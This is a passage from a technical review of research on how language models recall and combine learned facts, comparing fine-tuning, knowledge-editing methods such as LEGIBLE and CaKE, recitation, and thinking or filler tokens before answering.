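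Berglund and colleagues tested a model on facts about invented celebrities. When the facts were in the prompt, the model almost always matched a description to the right name. When it had learned them through fine-tuning instead, its accuracy was near zero, worse than guessing among the four names offered. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce.

The difference was smaller on other tasks. In one, the model learned from 69 examples like "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon" and had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning gave better results than chance, but putting the examples in the prompt worked much better. In another, 2,200 short articles described a hierarchy of made-up categories. Putting the articles in the prompt again worked better overall, although fine-tuning alone allowed some reversals, perhaps because other statements in the articles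 supported the same conclusion. Neither method worked well when the articles gave only one fact about a category.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's success with prompts to improve its training data. They had a language model restate each sentence in other words and in reverse. They also gave it the full set of documents and asked what followed from each one in combination with the others. Fine-tuning on the original texts and these additions came close to the prompt's results on the celebrity tests and exceeded them on many of the hierarchy tests.

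The additions state many of the conclusions that the fine-tuned model could not reach by itself. These conclusions are inferred before training, when the facts are in a prompt, so the model only has to store them. For the celebrities, the additions supply the missing direction, as in reverse training. This is practical, but someone has to anticipate which kinds of conclusion users will need.

Putting the facts in the prompt is also not always better than fine-tuning. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, ordinary fine-tuning did better on some tasks, including syllogisms in the hierarchy. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the larger model much worse at using facts in the prompt. Both models are now several generations old.

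Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, tested less artificial facts. They wrote 75 hypothetical news items about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events, with five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each. One item reports that mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as

(x + y) × y,

and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. A model that has only learned to repeat the definition will fail unless it can also apply it.

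Among Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, those with at least 3 billion did well when the news was in the prompt and poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone. The two smallest models did poorly even with the news in the prompt, so their failures are weak evidence of how fine-tuning stores facts.

Park and colleagues also had each model write additional training data for itself, either paraphrases, implications, or questions and answers. To produce the questions and answers, the model wrote questions about the news and answered them in a separate conversation that included the news. With the 14-billion-weight model, paraphrases were ineffective, but the other two methods helped considerably. Questions and answers worked best, and for larger models they almost closed the gap in mathematics and coding.

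Paraphrases failed here, although rewording was very effective with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. The biography questions asked for an attribute that the text stated, whereas these questions require the model to work something out from the news. Rewording can make a definition easier to retrieve without giving the model any practice in applying it.

The layout of the training data also matters. When Park and colleagues put the news item before each question and answer in the same training example, the models learned almost nothing. The models could already predict the answer from the news item, so training had little error to correct. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing, and it may also affect training on textbooks that state a definition and then use it repeatedly. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that their restatements helped more when they split the documents into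 separate sentences for training.

### Facts first learned by rote

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that repeating facts in training can help a model use them, provided that a different kind of training follows. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross. They first had a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights memorise the pairs of names, with a meaningless symbol between them in place of the relation.

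After 20 passes, the model correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about the facts. Accuracy rose to 76% after one more pass of training on 50 of the 100 facts for each relation, using a single meaningful wording, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" The model could now answer questions about facts it had learned only with the symbol, in wordings it had not trained on. It could also answer questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The method worked in eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights.

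More memorising in the first stage led to better results. For facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings after the second stage was 35% with three first-stage passes, 89% with six, and 98% with ten. Even one fact in one wording was enough to reach about 75% when the second stage lasted eight passes.

This seems to contradict the knowing-using gap and the failure of the memorised biographies, but the conditions differ. Wu and colleagues mainly test a single fact in new words, while Dai and colleagues' chaining questions require two facts at once. In the first stage, the answer also comes directly after the person's name and the symbol, with no birth date or university in between, which ties the fact to the name, as rewording and shuffling did for the biographies. In the second stage, the model then only has to learn that a question about someone's mother means the same as the symbol.

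The second stage also gives the model something new to learn. Dai and colleagues explain that once a model can repeat its training answers, the remaining error is too small to change the weights much. More training on the same questions may therefore achieve little, while a few questions in a new form produce errors that training can correct.

Wu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when the model had to combine facts. The model first memorised who was whose mother, then trained on both these facts and where each child had studied. It then had to name the university of a given mother's child. Accuracy was 14% without the memorising stage and stayed there after 5, 10 or 15 passes of memorising, then rose to 36% after 20. On a multiple-choice version with 100 options, accuracy was 16% after both 15 and 20 passes, so the rise to 36% may not be reliable.

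The open questions were also easier to pass, because the researchers accepted any reply with the right name in its first 50 tokens. A model could write the child's name before the university within that limit, in which case it would not have combined the facts latently. When the researchers put both facts in the prompt instead, accuracy was 95%.

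## Writing a new fact so that later steps can use it

Dai and colleagues' models memorised 1,000 new facts almost perfectly but answered few chaining questions that combined two of them. Either the weights lack something these questions need, or they store it where the rest of the computation doesn't use it. In the second case, developers wouldn't need to add more facts, but they would have to train the model on the same facts in a different way.

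### Copying a state to another layer

To tell the two cases apart, the researchers used a form of patching they call self-patching. They start with a question that a fine-tuned model gets wrong, such as which drug targets the genes that are active in embryos. They run the model on the question and save the hidden states at the tokens of "embryo" from one layer. Then they run it on the same question again, replace the hidden states at those tokens in a different layer with the saved ones, and let the model finish its answer. They repeat this for every pair of layers. Back-patching, which Biran and colleagues used on facts from pre-training, moves states only from later layers to earlier ones, while self-patching also moves them from earlier layers to later ones.

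In one set of experiments, researchers repeated the scan during training. Patching rarely helped before a model had memorised the facts. Around the time it memorised them, patching some pairs of layers began to give the right answer, although the model still failed without patching. More pairs worked with further training. In some runs, the model eventually answered the question without patching, while in others the number of working pairs stopped growing before that happened. Among the runs that eventually succeeded, at least one pair already gave the right answer at the moment of memorisation in 73% of the Llama runs and 63% of the Qwen runs, compared with 12% and 5% for the unpatched model.

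After models were trained on 1,000 facts at once, self-patching multiplied their chaining accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2, depending on the model and the facts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy on the biomedical questions rose from 12.4% to 50.4%. The patch adds nothing from outside the model, so the weights evidently held enough information to answer many of the questions the model had failed.

As with back-patching, these figures are upper limits, because a question counts as recovered if any of the 784 pairs of this Qwen model's 28 layers works. As a control, the researchers copied in states from an unrelated question, which recovered 19.4%, but they put those states only into the layer they came from, so the control had 28 attempts instead of 784. Comparing token positions gives better evidence. On about 500 questions the model had failed, patching at the entity's tokens recovered 64%, compared with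 14% at a random position.

The most useful states came from the early and late layers and worked when the researchers moved them into the middle layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the new fact in layers from which it doesn't reach the middle layers, where the model combines facts.

### Aligning two layers during training

To keep the weights changing after memorisation, Dai and colleagues add a second source of error, in a method called layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD). At the entity's tokens, it pulls the state from halfway through the network, h_mid, towards the state from three-quarters of the way through, h_late:

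alignment loss = |h_mid − h_late|² / |h_late|²

total loss = answer loss + λ × alignment loss.

Training treats h_late as fixed, so only the middle state moves towards it. λ sets the weight given to alignment. The table shows chaining accuracy with λ = 1, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning (%) | With LRSD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 8.5 | 16.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 9.6 | 18.7 |
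| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 13.2 | 15.7 |

Recall of the single facts stayed at about 98%. The gain is consistent but small compared with the 54.2% that self-patching reached with the larger Qwen model. The researchers chose the two layers by comparing chaining accuracy on that model, and its average includes one of those trial runs, so its figure may be slightly too high.

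The trial runs also cast some doubt on the explanation. In them, pulling layer 18 towards the earlier layer 11 raised accuracy to 15.9%, compared with 10.2% for plain fine-tuning, so the benefit doesn't depend on moving information from late layers to middle ones.

### The state that the second step needs

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives a more specific account of what is missing from the middle layers. Shi mostly edits one fact at a time, usually to something false, and then asks two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. If the edited fact is the second step, its new object is the answer, which fine-tuning has just trained the model to produce. Accuracy on these questions after plain fine-tuning is 81% to 89%. If the edited fact is the first step, its new object is only the bridge entity that links the two facts, and the answer is something the model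 learned about that entity in pre-training.

Shi collected 213 questions of the second kind. After plain fine-tuning, three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each answered 30% of them correctly. Yet the models repeated the edited fact 97% to 100% of the time, and before fine-tuning they could recall 86% to 91% of the second facts.

In one case, the edit makes the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, and the question asks for the official language of her country of citizenship. The fine-tuned model answered "Latvia", the bridge entity. In another, the edit moves the invention of gelato to Portugal, and the question asks for the capital of the country where gelato originated. The model answered "Rome", which was the correct answer before the edit.

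Shi first tested unedited models to find out where the network uses the bridge entity. Shi ran a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Latvia", through the model and saved the hidden state at the country's name. Shi then inserted that state at the end of a phrase describing the bridge entity, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", within a question about the second fact. In the early to middle layers, this raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, close to the 22–34% the models reached when the question named the entity. In late layers it did not help.

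In a second test, Shi blocked attention from later positions to the bridge phrase, starting at a chosen layer. Qwen 2.5, which has 28 layers, kept 99% of its correct answers when the block began at layer 24 and 86% when it began at layer 22. Information about the bridge entity therefore reaches later positions over a long range of layers, ending at about layer 24.

Fine-tuning hardly changes the representation of the bridge entity in that range. At layer 24, the state at the end of the bridge phrase was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and 38% afterwards. When Shi replaced that state at a single layer with the unedited model's state for the new entity, accuracy in Qwen 2.5 rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

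This patch shows that the second lookup still works when it starts from the right state. Unlike self-patching, it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model holds the correct bridge entity in a usable form, because the patch supplies that entity.

### Training the bridge phrase directly

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce that state itself. For Lipnitskaya, ordinary training on the edited sentence and six paraphrases teaches the model to output "Latvia". LEGIBLE adds a few short descriptions of the bridge entity, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". Let h be the model's state at the last token of such a description at layer 24, and e the unedited model's state at "Latvia" in "This is about Latvia", at the same layer. The added loss is

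L_read = |h − e|² / |e|².

If each state had only two numbers and e were (3, 4), then |e|² would be 25. A bridge state of (6, 4) would give a loss of 9/25 = 0.36, and a state of (4, 4) would give 1/25 = 0.04. In Qwen 2.5, the median loss on the test questions was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after plain fine-tuning and 0.16 after LEGIBLE.

Pulling Lipnitskaya's country towards Latvia could also pull other people's countries there. A second term, L_keep, penalises changes in the same descriptions for three other people. If s is one of them, h_s the model's present state for that person's country and h⁰_s the state before the edit, then

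L_keep = average over s of |h_s − h⁰_s|² / |h⁰_s|²

total loss = L_text + 3 × (L_read + L_keep),

where L_text is the ordinary next-token loss. The model itself supplies the word "country" or "citizenship" for the descriptions, and training includes no two-hop questions. After this training, Qwen 2.5 answered "Latvian" to the question about Lipnitskaya and "Lisbon" to the one about gelato.

On the 213 questions, LEGIBLE scored 71% with Qwen 2.5, 62% with Llama 3 and 63% with Qwen3. The unedited models scored 54%, 51% and 52% on the same chains with the original facts. Accuracy was about the same on the three-quarters of questions that did not repeat any training description word for word.

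The scoring is lenient. Shi asks each question in two forms and counts it as correct if either reply contains the right name. A stricter score, which rejects replies that also name the bridge entity or the old answer, lowers LEGIBLE to 45–53%, the original facts to 30–37%, and plain fine-tuning to 11–21%.

Shi concludes that facts learned this way "compose more often than the model's own knowledge". The two sets of chains end in different second facts, such as the languages of Latvia and Russia, so one set could be easier. To remove this difference, Shi trained Qwen 2.5 on the true first facts, which it already knew, and asked the original questions. Accuracy rose from 54% to 67% with LEGIBLE and fell to 46% with plain fine-tuning on the same sentences. But the improvement barely extended beyond the retrained facts. After Shi retrained 120 facts of one relation, accuracy on others of the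 same kind was 56% instead of 54%.

### What other methods train the bridge to become

Other researchers have tried giving the model practice in using the new fact. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write exercises for each edit. If someone has become a citizen of Japan, one exercise describes a book with Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then asks on which page the person's country appears. The model being edited has to retrieve Japan and then use it to find the page. In another exercise, three people wear different colours, and the model has to name the country of the person in green.

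Yao and colleagues report that Llama 3 answered 57.3% of multi-hop questions in MQuAKE correctly after editing with CaKE, against 27.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 61.4% and 24.9%. The Qwen comparison is weak because ordinary fine-tuning cut that model's accuracy on the single-step questions from 73.4% to 35.1%, so it often failed on the individual steps it needed to combine.

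In Shi's tests, where fine-tuning did teach the single facts, CaKE did no better than plain fine-tuning on the 213 questions. Its exercises train the model to output an answer but set no target for the bridge entity's state. Shi attributes CaKE's gains to questions whose answers appear in its training text.

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) use self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers. If the new fact is that Robert Sterling is chief executive of McDonald's, the model writes questions such as what slogan his company uses. One copy of the model, the teacher, has a short story about the appointment in its prompt when it answers. The other copy, the student, usually receives only the question, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

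The 32-billion-weight Qwen3 student correctly answered 89.0% of questions about the false facts in MQuAKE without thinking first. The same procedure with questions about single facts reached 36.0%, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 23.7%. Some of the model's practice questions may cover the same follow-up facts as the test, which would make the test easier.

Thinking sometimes undid the edits. When the researchers trained the student only on final answers, turning thinking on cut accuracy on these questions from 89.0% to 43.6%. In one reply, the model recalled an edited marriage, called it fictional and went back to what it had learned in pre-training. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers raised the score with thinking to 83.0%. With realistic updates about invented people, thinking raised accuracy on questions that needed two or three new facts from 71.9% to 99.0%.

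Shi's version of self-distillation did much worse, but it used about five questions per edit and gave the teacher only the new fact. Gao and colleagues got substantially worse results when they replaced their stories with bare facts, so Shi's test doesn't show how well the full method works.

Another approach edits selected weights. AlphaEdit changes the early MLP layers, where the network looks up the subject of a fact, and constrains the change so that it affects other facts as little as possible. It attaches the new country to the skater's name at the point where later layers look for it, although it sets no target for the bridge phrase. The edit works if the question includes the skater's name.

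When the edited fact is the second step, its subject is the bridge entity, which the question never names. Models edited with AlphaEdit answered only 2% to 12% of such questions correctly. Yao and colleagues explain that a change in early layers takes effect only if those layers process the subject, while a change in late layers comes too late for a fact used as the first step.

The table compares the methods in Shi's experiments. The ranges cover the three models. The last column counts facts of the same relation, about other subjects, that the model answered correctly both before and after the edit.

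| Method | What training pulls the bridge entity's state towards | Accuracy on the 213 questions (%) | Neighbouring facts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | | 51–54 | |
| Plain fine-tuning | no target | 30 | 26–42 |
| CaKE | no target, but practice in using the fact | 27–34 | 25–39 |
| Self-distillation, Shi's version | no direct target; answers given with the fact in the prompt | 34–38 | 33–43 |
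| Logit-lens loss | a state that predicts the entity's name | 26–30 | 16–41 |
| Embedding loss | the vector of the entity's name as an input token | 15–26 | 9–31 |
| LRSD | the model's own later layer, at the subject | 11–25 | 3–16 |
| AlphaEdit | no target; changes the lookup of the subject | 46–53 | 93–99 |
| LEGIBLE | the state for the entity's name in a neutral sentence | 62–71 | 46–66 |

The two losses in the middle of the table come from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, which tried them on invented facts without success. Shi also tested LEGIBLE on that paper's questions about invented people and real entities, such as which city has the bridge where someone works. With 20 facts injected at once, Llama 3 answered 49% of the questions correctly after LEGIBLE, compared with 17% after plain fine-tuning and at most 22% with either loss. It scored 67% when the question named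 the real entity.

Shi's comparison of targets is the best evidence for the explanation. When Shi kept the layer, the descriptions and the rest of the loss the same but pulled the bridge state towards a vector for producing the entity's name, accuracy was 22% to 23%. Pulling it towards an unrelated entity's state gave 15% to 23%. Across 18 variants on Qwen 2.5, accuracy also rose almost linearly with the share of layers in which the bridge state was closer to the new entity than to the old one (a correlation of 0.95). But several of these variants are LEGIBLE at different strengths, so they are not 18 independent tests.

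### Why LRSD helps in one study and hurts in another

LRSD nearly doubled chaining accuracy in Qwen models in its authors' tests, but in Shi's it scored below plain fine-tuning on all three models. Shi used the published settings with λ = 1, so a mistake in the configuration is an unlikely explanation. The experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Dai and colleagues | Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (billion weights) | 1–3 | 7–8 |
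| Facts trained together | 1,000 | one edit at a time |
| New facts in each chain | both | the first only |
| Counts as correct | exact match of the whole reply | right name anywhere in a short reply |

The third difference probably matters most. In Shi's test, the second fact comes from pre-training, so a method that damages old facts will fail even if it injects the new one well. After LRSD, Llama 3 kept only 7% of the unrelated facts it had answered correctly before, compared with 65% after plain fine-tuning. In Dai and colleagues' test, training supplied both facts of each chain, so the same damage would hardly have affected the score.

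Training on a single edit may also cause more damage, because such a small training set does nothing to keep the model's other states from changing along with the middle layer. This would explain why pulling one layer towards another did not harm recall in a run with 1,000 facts. Dai and colleagues also got gains with a λ of 0.1, which might do less harm in Shi's setting. Measuring how many old facts the model retains in the 1,000-fact runs would show whether LRSD's gain comes with the same damage.

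### Damage to neighbouring facts

LEGIBLE also damages other facts, though less than plain fine-tuning does. With Llama 3, it kept 46% of the neighbouring facts and 79% of the unrelated ones. A model that learns one person's new citizenship and then gives the wrong country for half of the other people would be of little use. An earlier version without the L_keep term kept only 8% of the neighbouring facts in Llama 3. In a small test on Qwen 2.5, holding 30 other subjects in place instead of three raised the share kept from 64% to 80% without lowering accuracy on first-step questions, but AlphaEdit still keeps far more.

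The tests were also limited in model size and number of edits. Shi's largest model, a Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion weights, answered 78% of the 213 questions with LEGIBLE, 61% with its original facts and 38% after plain fine-tuning. In the main tests, Shi trained a separate set of added weights for each edit, and the tests with many facts at once included at most 213. A developer updating a model would need to add thousands of facts to the same weights. The LEGIBLE and LRSD results each come from a single recent preprint.

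### When the second fact is new too

LEGIBLE relies on a second fact that the model can already use as a second step. In Shi's tests, LEGIBLE answered 85% to 89% of the chains in which both facts were edited. However, the answers to these chains are words the model has just learned to produce, and plain fine-tuning also does well on such questions. A model with 1,000 new facts in the same weights can't rely on producing the most recently learned word.

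Writing the bridge entity in the right form would not be enough if the model had never used the second fact as a second step in training. The small transformer of Zhang and colleagues failed in this case. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tests a possible remedy on artificial data, which is to train on examples that map each bridge entity to itself as well as on the single facts. These examples are much like the sentences that Ma and colleagues used against reversal failure.

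Without these examples, a network can learn the two facts using unrelated representations of the entity they share. The models trained on the examples could answer two-hop questions without having seen any in training. If the same holds for ordinary language, a developer could prepare new facts for use as second steps by adding one such example per entity, which is much less work than writing out the combinations.

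## Recitation and self-generated context

LEGIBLE and the other methods for injecting facts change a model's weights. A model can also recover some stored facts with its weights unchanged if it writes other text before it answers. That text can supply words missing from the question, including words that usually came before the answer in the training text.

### Reciting a passage, then answering

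Few students can immediately name the tenth decimal of π, but one who has memorised 3.1415926535 can recite the digits and count to the tenth, which is 5. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*. Textbooks often print the digits in order but hardly ever state that "the tenth decimal of π is 5". Similarly, a model may produce a fact more easily inside a familiar kind of passage than as a bare answer.

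Their method, recite-and-answer, has two steps:

1. The prompt gives a few example questions, each with a passage that contains the answer, and then the new question. The model continues by writing a passage of its own.
2. A second prompt puts this passage before the new question, and the model answers it.

The task is closed-book, so the model generates the passage from its weights. Because a recited passage may be wrong, the researchers sampled 20 passages for each question, had the model answer from each one, and took the most common answer. They reasoned that a fact often appears in several documents, so different passages can lead to the same answer. For example, a model could recall that Queen Elizabeth II opened London Bridge in March 1973 from an article about the bridge or from one about that month.

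The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted one. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google, and HotpotQA contains questions whose answers require information from several documents. All the models are several generations old.

| Questions | Model | Straight answer (%) | 20 recitations and a vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | UL2, 20 billion weights | 10.2 | 14.2 |
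| Natural Questions | PaLM, 62 billion | 25.8 | 28.7 |
| Natural Questions | Codex | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| TriviaQA | UL2, 20 billion | 48.7 | 53.4 |
| TriviaQA | OPT, 30 billion | 45.9 | 49.0 |
| HotpotQA | PaLM, 62 billion | 20.5 | 26.5 |

These figures compare a vote over 20 attempts with a single attempt, so voting may explain part of the gain. On HotpotQA, the researchers also took a vote over 20 chains of thought, which allows a fairer comparison. PaLM scored 23.7% with this method, about halfway between its scores for answering directly and for reciting first.

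Sun and colleagues also analyzed UL2's errors on TriviaQA. For 21% of the questions, none of the 20 passages contained the right answer. For another 20%, the model gave the right answer at least once, but a different answer won the vote. The model rarely overlooked an answer that it had recited, so the main difficulties were reciting a useful passage and choosing between conflicting answers. About a quarter of the correct individual attempts followed a passage that didn't contain the answer. The model could perhaps have given some of these answers without reciting anything, but the passage may also have helped by stating related facts.

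More randomness in sampling gives more varied passages but also more errors. To get variety without the errors, the researchers trained PaLM to begin each passage with a label containing a Wikipedia page's title, its section headings and a paragraph number. The model then sampled different labels and wrote the most probable passage for each. This raised its score on Natural Questions from 28.7% to 32.2%, although some of the improvement may come from the extra training on Wikipedia paragraphs.

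Recited passages were sometimes more useful than ones from a simple keyword search of Wikipedia. Codex scored 35.8% with its own recitations and 33.2% with the top search result. UL2, a weaker model, did better with the search result, at 16.3% against 14.2%. Both did far better with a passage that people had marked as containing the answer, with Codex scoring 49.3% and UL2 41.0%. *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022) uses a similar method, where a model generates a document about the question and then uses it to find the answer.

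### Thinking about a single fact

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether thinking helps models answer questions that, unlike maths problems or two-hop questions, have no steps to write out, such as who wrote a certain book. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with thinking on or off. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA. The other half came from EntityQuestions and were about the maker of a product, a musician's label, the author of a work or a person's spouse.

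Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. For a question that a model gets right twice in 100 attempts, pass@1 is 0.02 and pass@10 is 0.19. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

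Thinking brought out answers that the models almost never reached without it. The gap between scores with thinking on and off lasted up to k = 100 attempts and often widened. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k. If thinking only made a model more likely to give answers that it already gave occasionally, the gap would have narrowed as k grew, because the model would have reached the same answers without thinking after enough attempts.

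To summarise the gain in one number, the researchers averaged the relative improvement over all values of k, giving more weight to larger ones:

Ω = [Σ k × (on_k − off_k) / off_k] / Σ k,

where on_k and off_k are pass@k with thinking on and off. Ω was highest for the weakest model, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that weaker models retrieve less of what they have stored. A relative measure favours this result, however. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as an improvement of 100%, and a rise from 50% to 60% as only 20%.

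The gain from thinking doesn't seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and thinking helped no more with the complex questions than with these. But there were few complex questions, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

### Filler in place of thinking

Thinking could help regardless of its content, as filler did on two-hop questions, because it gives the network more computation before it answers. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

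A model might also answer better in thinking mode because its developers trained it more in that mode. To test this, the researchers tried writing the filler sentence only once. This did consistently worse than repeating the sentence, so the length of the filler matters.

One question asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. With thinking off, the model wrongly answered 2019. With thinking on, it restated the question, planned a web search that it couldn't run, and correctly answered 2018. It also answered 2018 after filler as long as its thinking, but gave a wrong answer when the filler was a single sentence. This example is weak evidence by itself, since a model that assigns similar probabilities to neighbouring years may switch between them for many reasons.

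On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined steadily up to 16,000. No amount of filler fully matched real thinking, but filler produced most of the gain in accuracy when the model gave a single answer. Real thinking reached 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, measured on slightly fewer questions. The content of the thinking probably matters more for answers that a model reaches only after many attempts.

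Filler improved performance on letter questions for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, even though neither model had reinforcement learning aimed at chains of thought. Brauer and colleagues also found that 50 counting tokens raised Kimi's accuracy on an addition task from 27.3% to 35.6%.

### Related facts

When Gekhman and colleagues read the models' thinking, they found few chains of reasoning. The models mostly listed possible answers, recalled facts on the same topic or described how they would search for the answer. The researchers suggest that the recalled facts make the answer easier to retrieve, and call this factual priming. They compare it to a theory of human memory in which thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to recall.

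To test the idea, they separated the facts from the rest of the thinking:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had stated in its thinking.
2. Further prompts removed facts that were already in the question, and any fact that linked the right answer, or the model's own answer, to the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the remaining facts along with the question and answered with thinking off.

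As a control, the model received text of the same length that only repeated "There is no factual information in the context." It did considerably better with the facts, which recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. It did better still when the researchers turned thinking on and replaced the original thinking with the list of facts. On EntityQuestions, this matched full thinking with far less text.

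One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, the model answered Jitari Malla, but with thinking on, it listed all ten kings and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the other facts it had listed, with thinking off, and it again answered correctly. When given control text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

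In this case the facts probably helped because they restored an order the model had learned in training. A document that lists Nepal's kings gives the tenth straight after the ninth, so a model with the first nine in its context only has to continue the list. The Wikipedia passage in Calderon and colleagues' storage test helps in the same way, although the researchers supply that passage rather than having the model write it.

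A fact on the list could still give the answer away by mentioning it in another context, so the researchers repeated the test after removing every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the model still did considerably better than with the control text. The filtered lists may still contain hints, because the model wrote its thinking while working towards an answer. For example, a fact about a book's characters could point to the book without naming it.

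### Invented facts

A model that writes its own context can write false statements into it. Gekhman and colleagues took 100 samples of thinking per question and checked each fact in them with a separate request to Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. They compared samples whose facts were all correct with samples that contained at least one false fact.

| Facts in the thinking | Correct final answers, SimpleQA-Verified (%) | Correct final answers, EntityQuestions (%) |
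|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| At least one false | 26.4 | 32.2 |

Much of this difference may reflect how hard the questions are, since a model that has learned little about a person will tend to get both the surrounding facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared the two kinds of sample within each question, and the gap became much smaller but did not disappear. They fitted a line predicting a question's success rate after false facts from its success rate after correct ones, and the slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the line starts near zero, a question that the model answers correctly 50% of the time after correct facts would be answered correctly about 42% of the time after false ones.

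Even this comparison can't show that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because an unlucky early word in the thinking could lead to both. Inserting a false fact into otherwise correct thinking and regenerating the answer would test this more directly.

The researchers also estimated how much accuracy would improve if a system kept only the better samples.

| Samples kept | SimpleQA-Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
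|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Only those that state facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Only those whose stated facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

Checking the facts requires a web search, and a system that can search the web could look up the answer directly. The result is more useful for training, where developers could reward a model for thinking that states correct facts. Gekhman and colleagues suggest this but did not try it.

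### What thinking recovers on WikiProfile

SimpleQA can't show whether a model had stored the facts it recovers, but WikiProfile tests storage separately. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking let the models retrieve 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not give directly. For facts the models had not stored, the figure was only 5% to 20%.

Thinking also narrowed the gaps between kinds of question. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, which cut the gap from 21.4 points to 12.5. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest.

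But a group with more failures also has more room for improvement. GPT-5 without thinking failed on about 17% of its stored facts in the direct direction and 26% in reverse, so thinking recovered similar shares of the failures, roughly 70% in the direct direction and 73% in reverse. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking recovered about 73% of the failures on popular facts but only 55% of those on rare ones, so rare facts remain harder to recover by this measure.

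Answering a reverse question with the help of thinking also doesn't show that a model has stored the reverse link. The model could list candidate answers and check each one in the direct direction, as it can with multiple-choice options. This is plausible, since Gekhman and colleagues often saw such lists in the thinking they read.

### Lucky attempts and inference

Thinking could raise scores without improving recall if it only made a model's answers more varied. A model that gives the same wrong venue for Oasis's first gig eight times out of eight might, with thinking, try several venues and name the correct one, the Boardwalk, twice. Calderon and colleagues tested this by counting the questions a model answers correctly in at least a given share of its eight attempts. More variety can increase the number of questions with one or two correct answers, but it can't make a model answer correctly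 seven times out of eight.

In the models trained to think, thinking raised the count at every threshold, including the highest, so luck alone can't explain the gain. Luck does fit the results for the three larger Gemma 3 models, which became less consistent when prompted to think. GPT-4.1, also prompted to think, gained modestly at every threshold. The prompted models also differ from those trained to think in size and training data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of training a model to think.

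A model might also infer an answer it never stored. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that recalls that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played in the 1990s, and concludes that Oasis probably played its first gig there. They argue that such inference should work whether or not the model has stored the answer, whereas thinking recovered far more stored facts than unstored ones. They add that each of their questions requires only one fact, so recall is the simpler explanation.

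They accept that the difference between stored and unstored facts doesn't rule out inference. A model that has never learned where Oasis first played has probably also learned less about Manchester's clubs, so it would have less to infer from. The low figure for unstored facts still gives a rough upper limit on how often a model can reach an answer it hasn't stored. A stricter test would use invented biographies with randomly drawn attributes, like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, so that no other fact could help a model guess an attribute.

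### Training a model to search its memory

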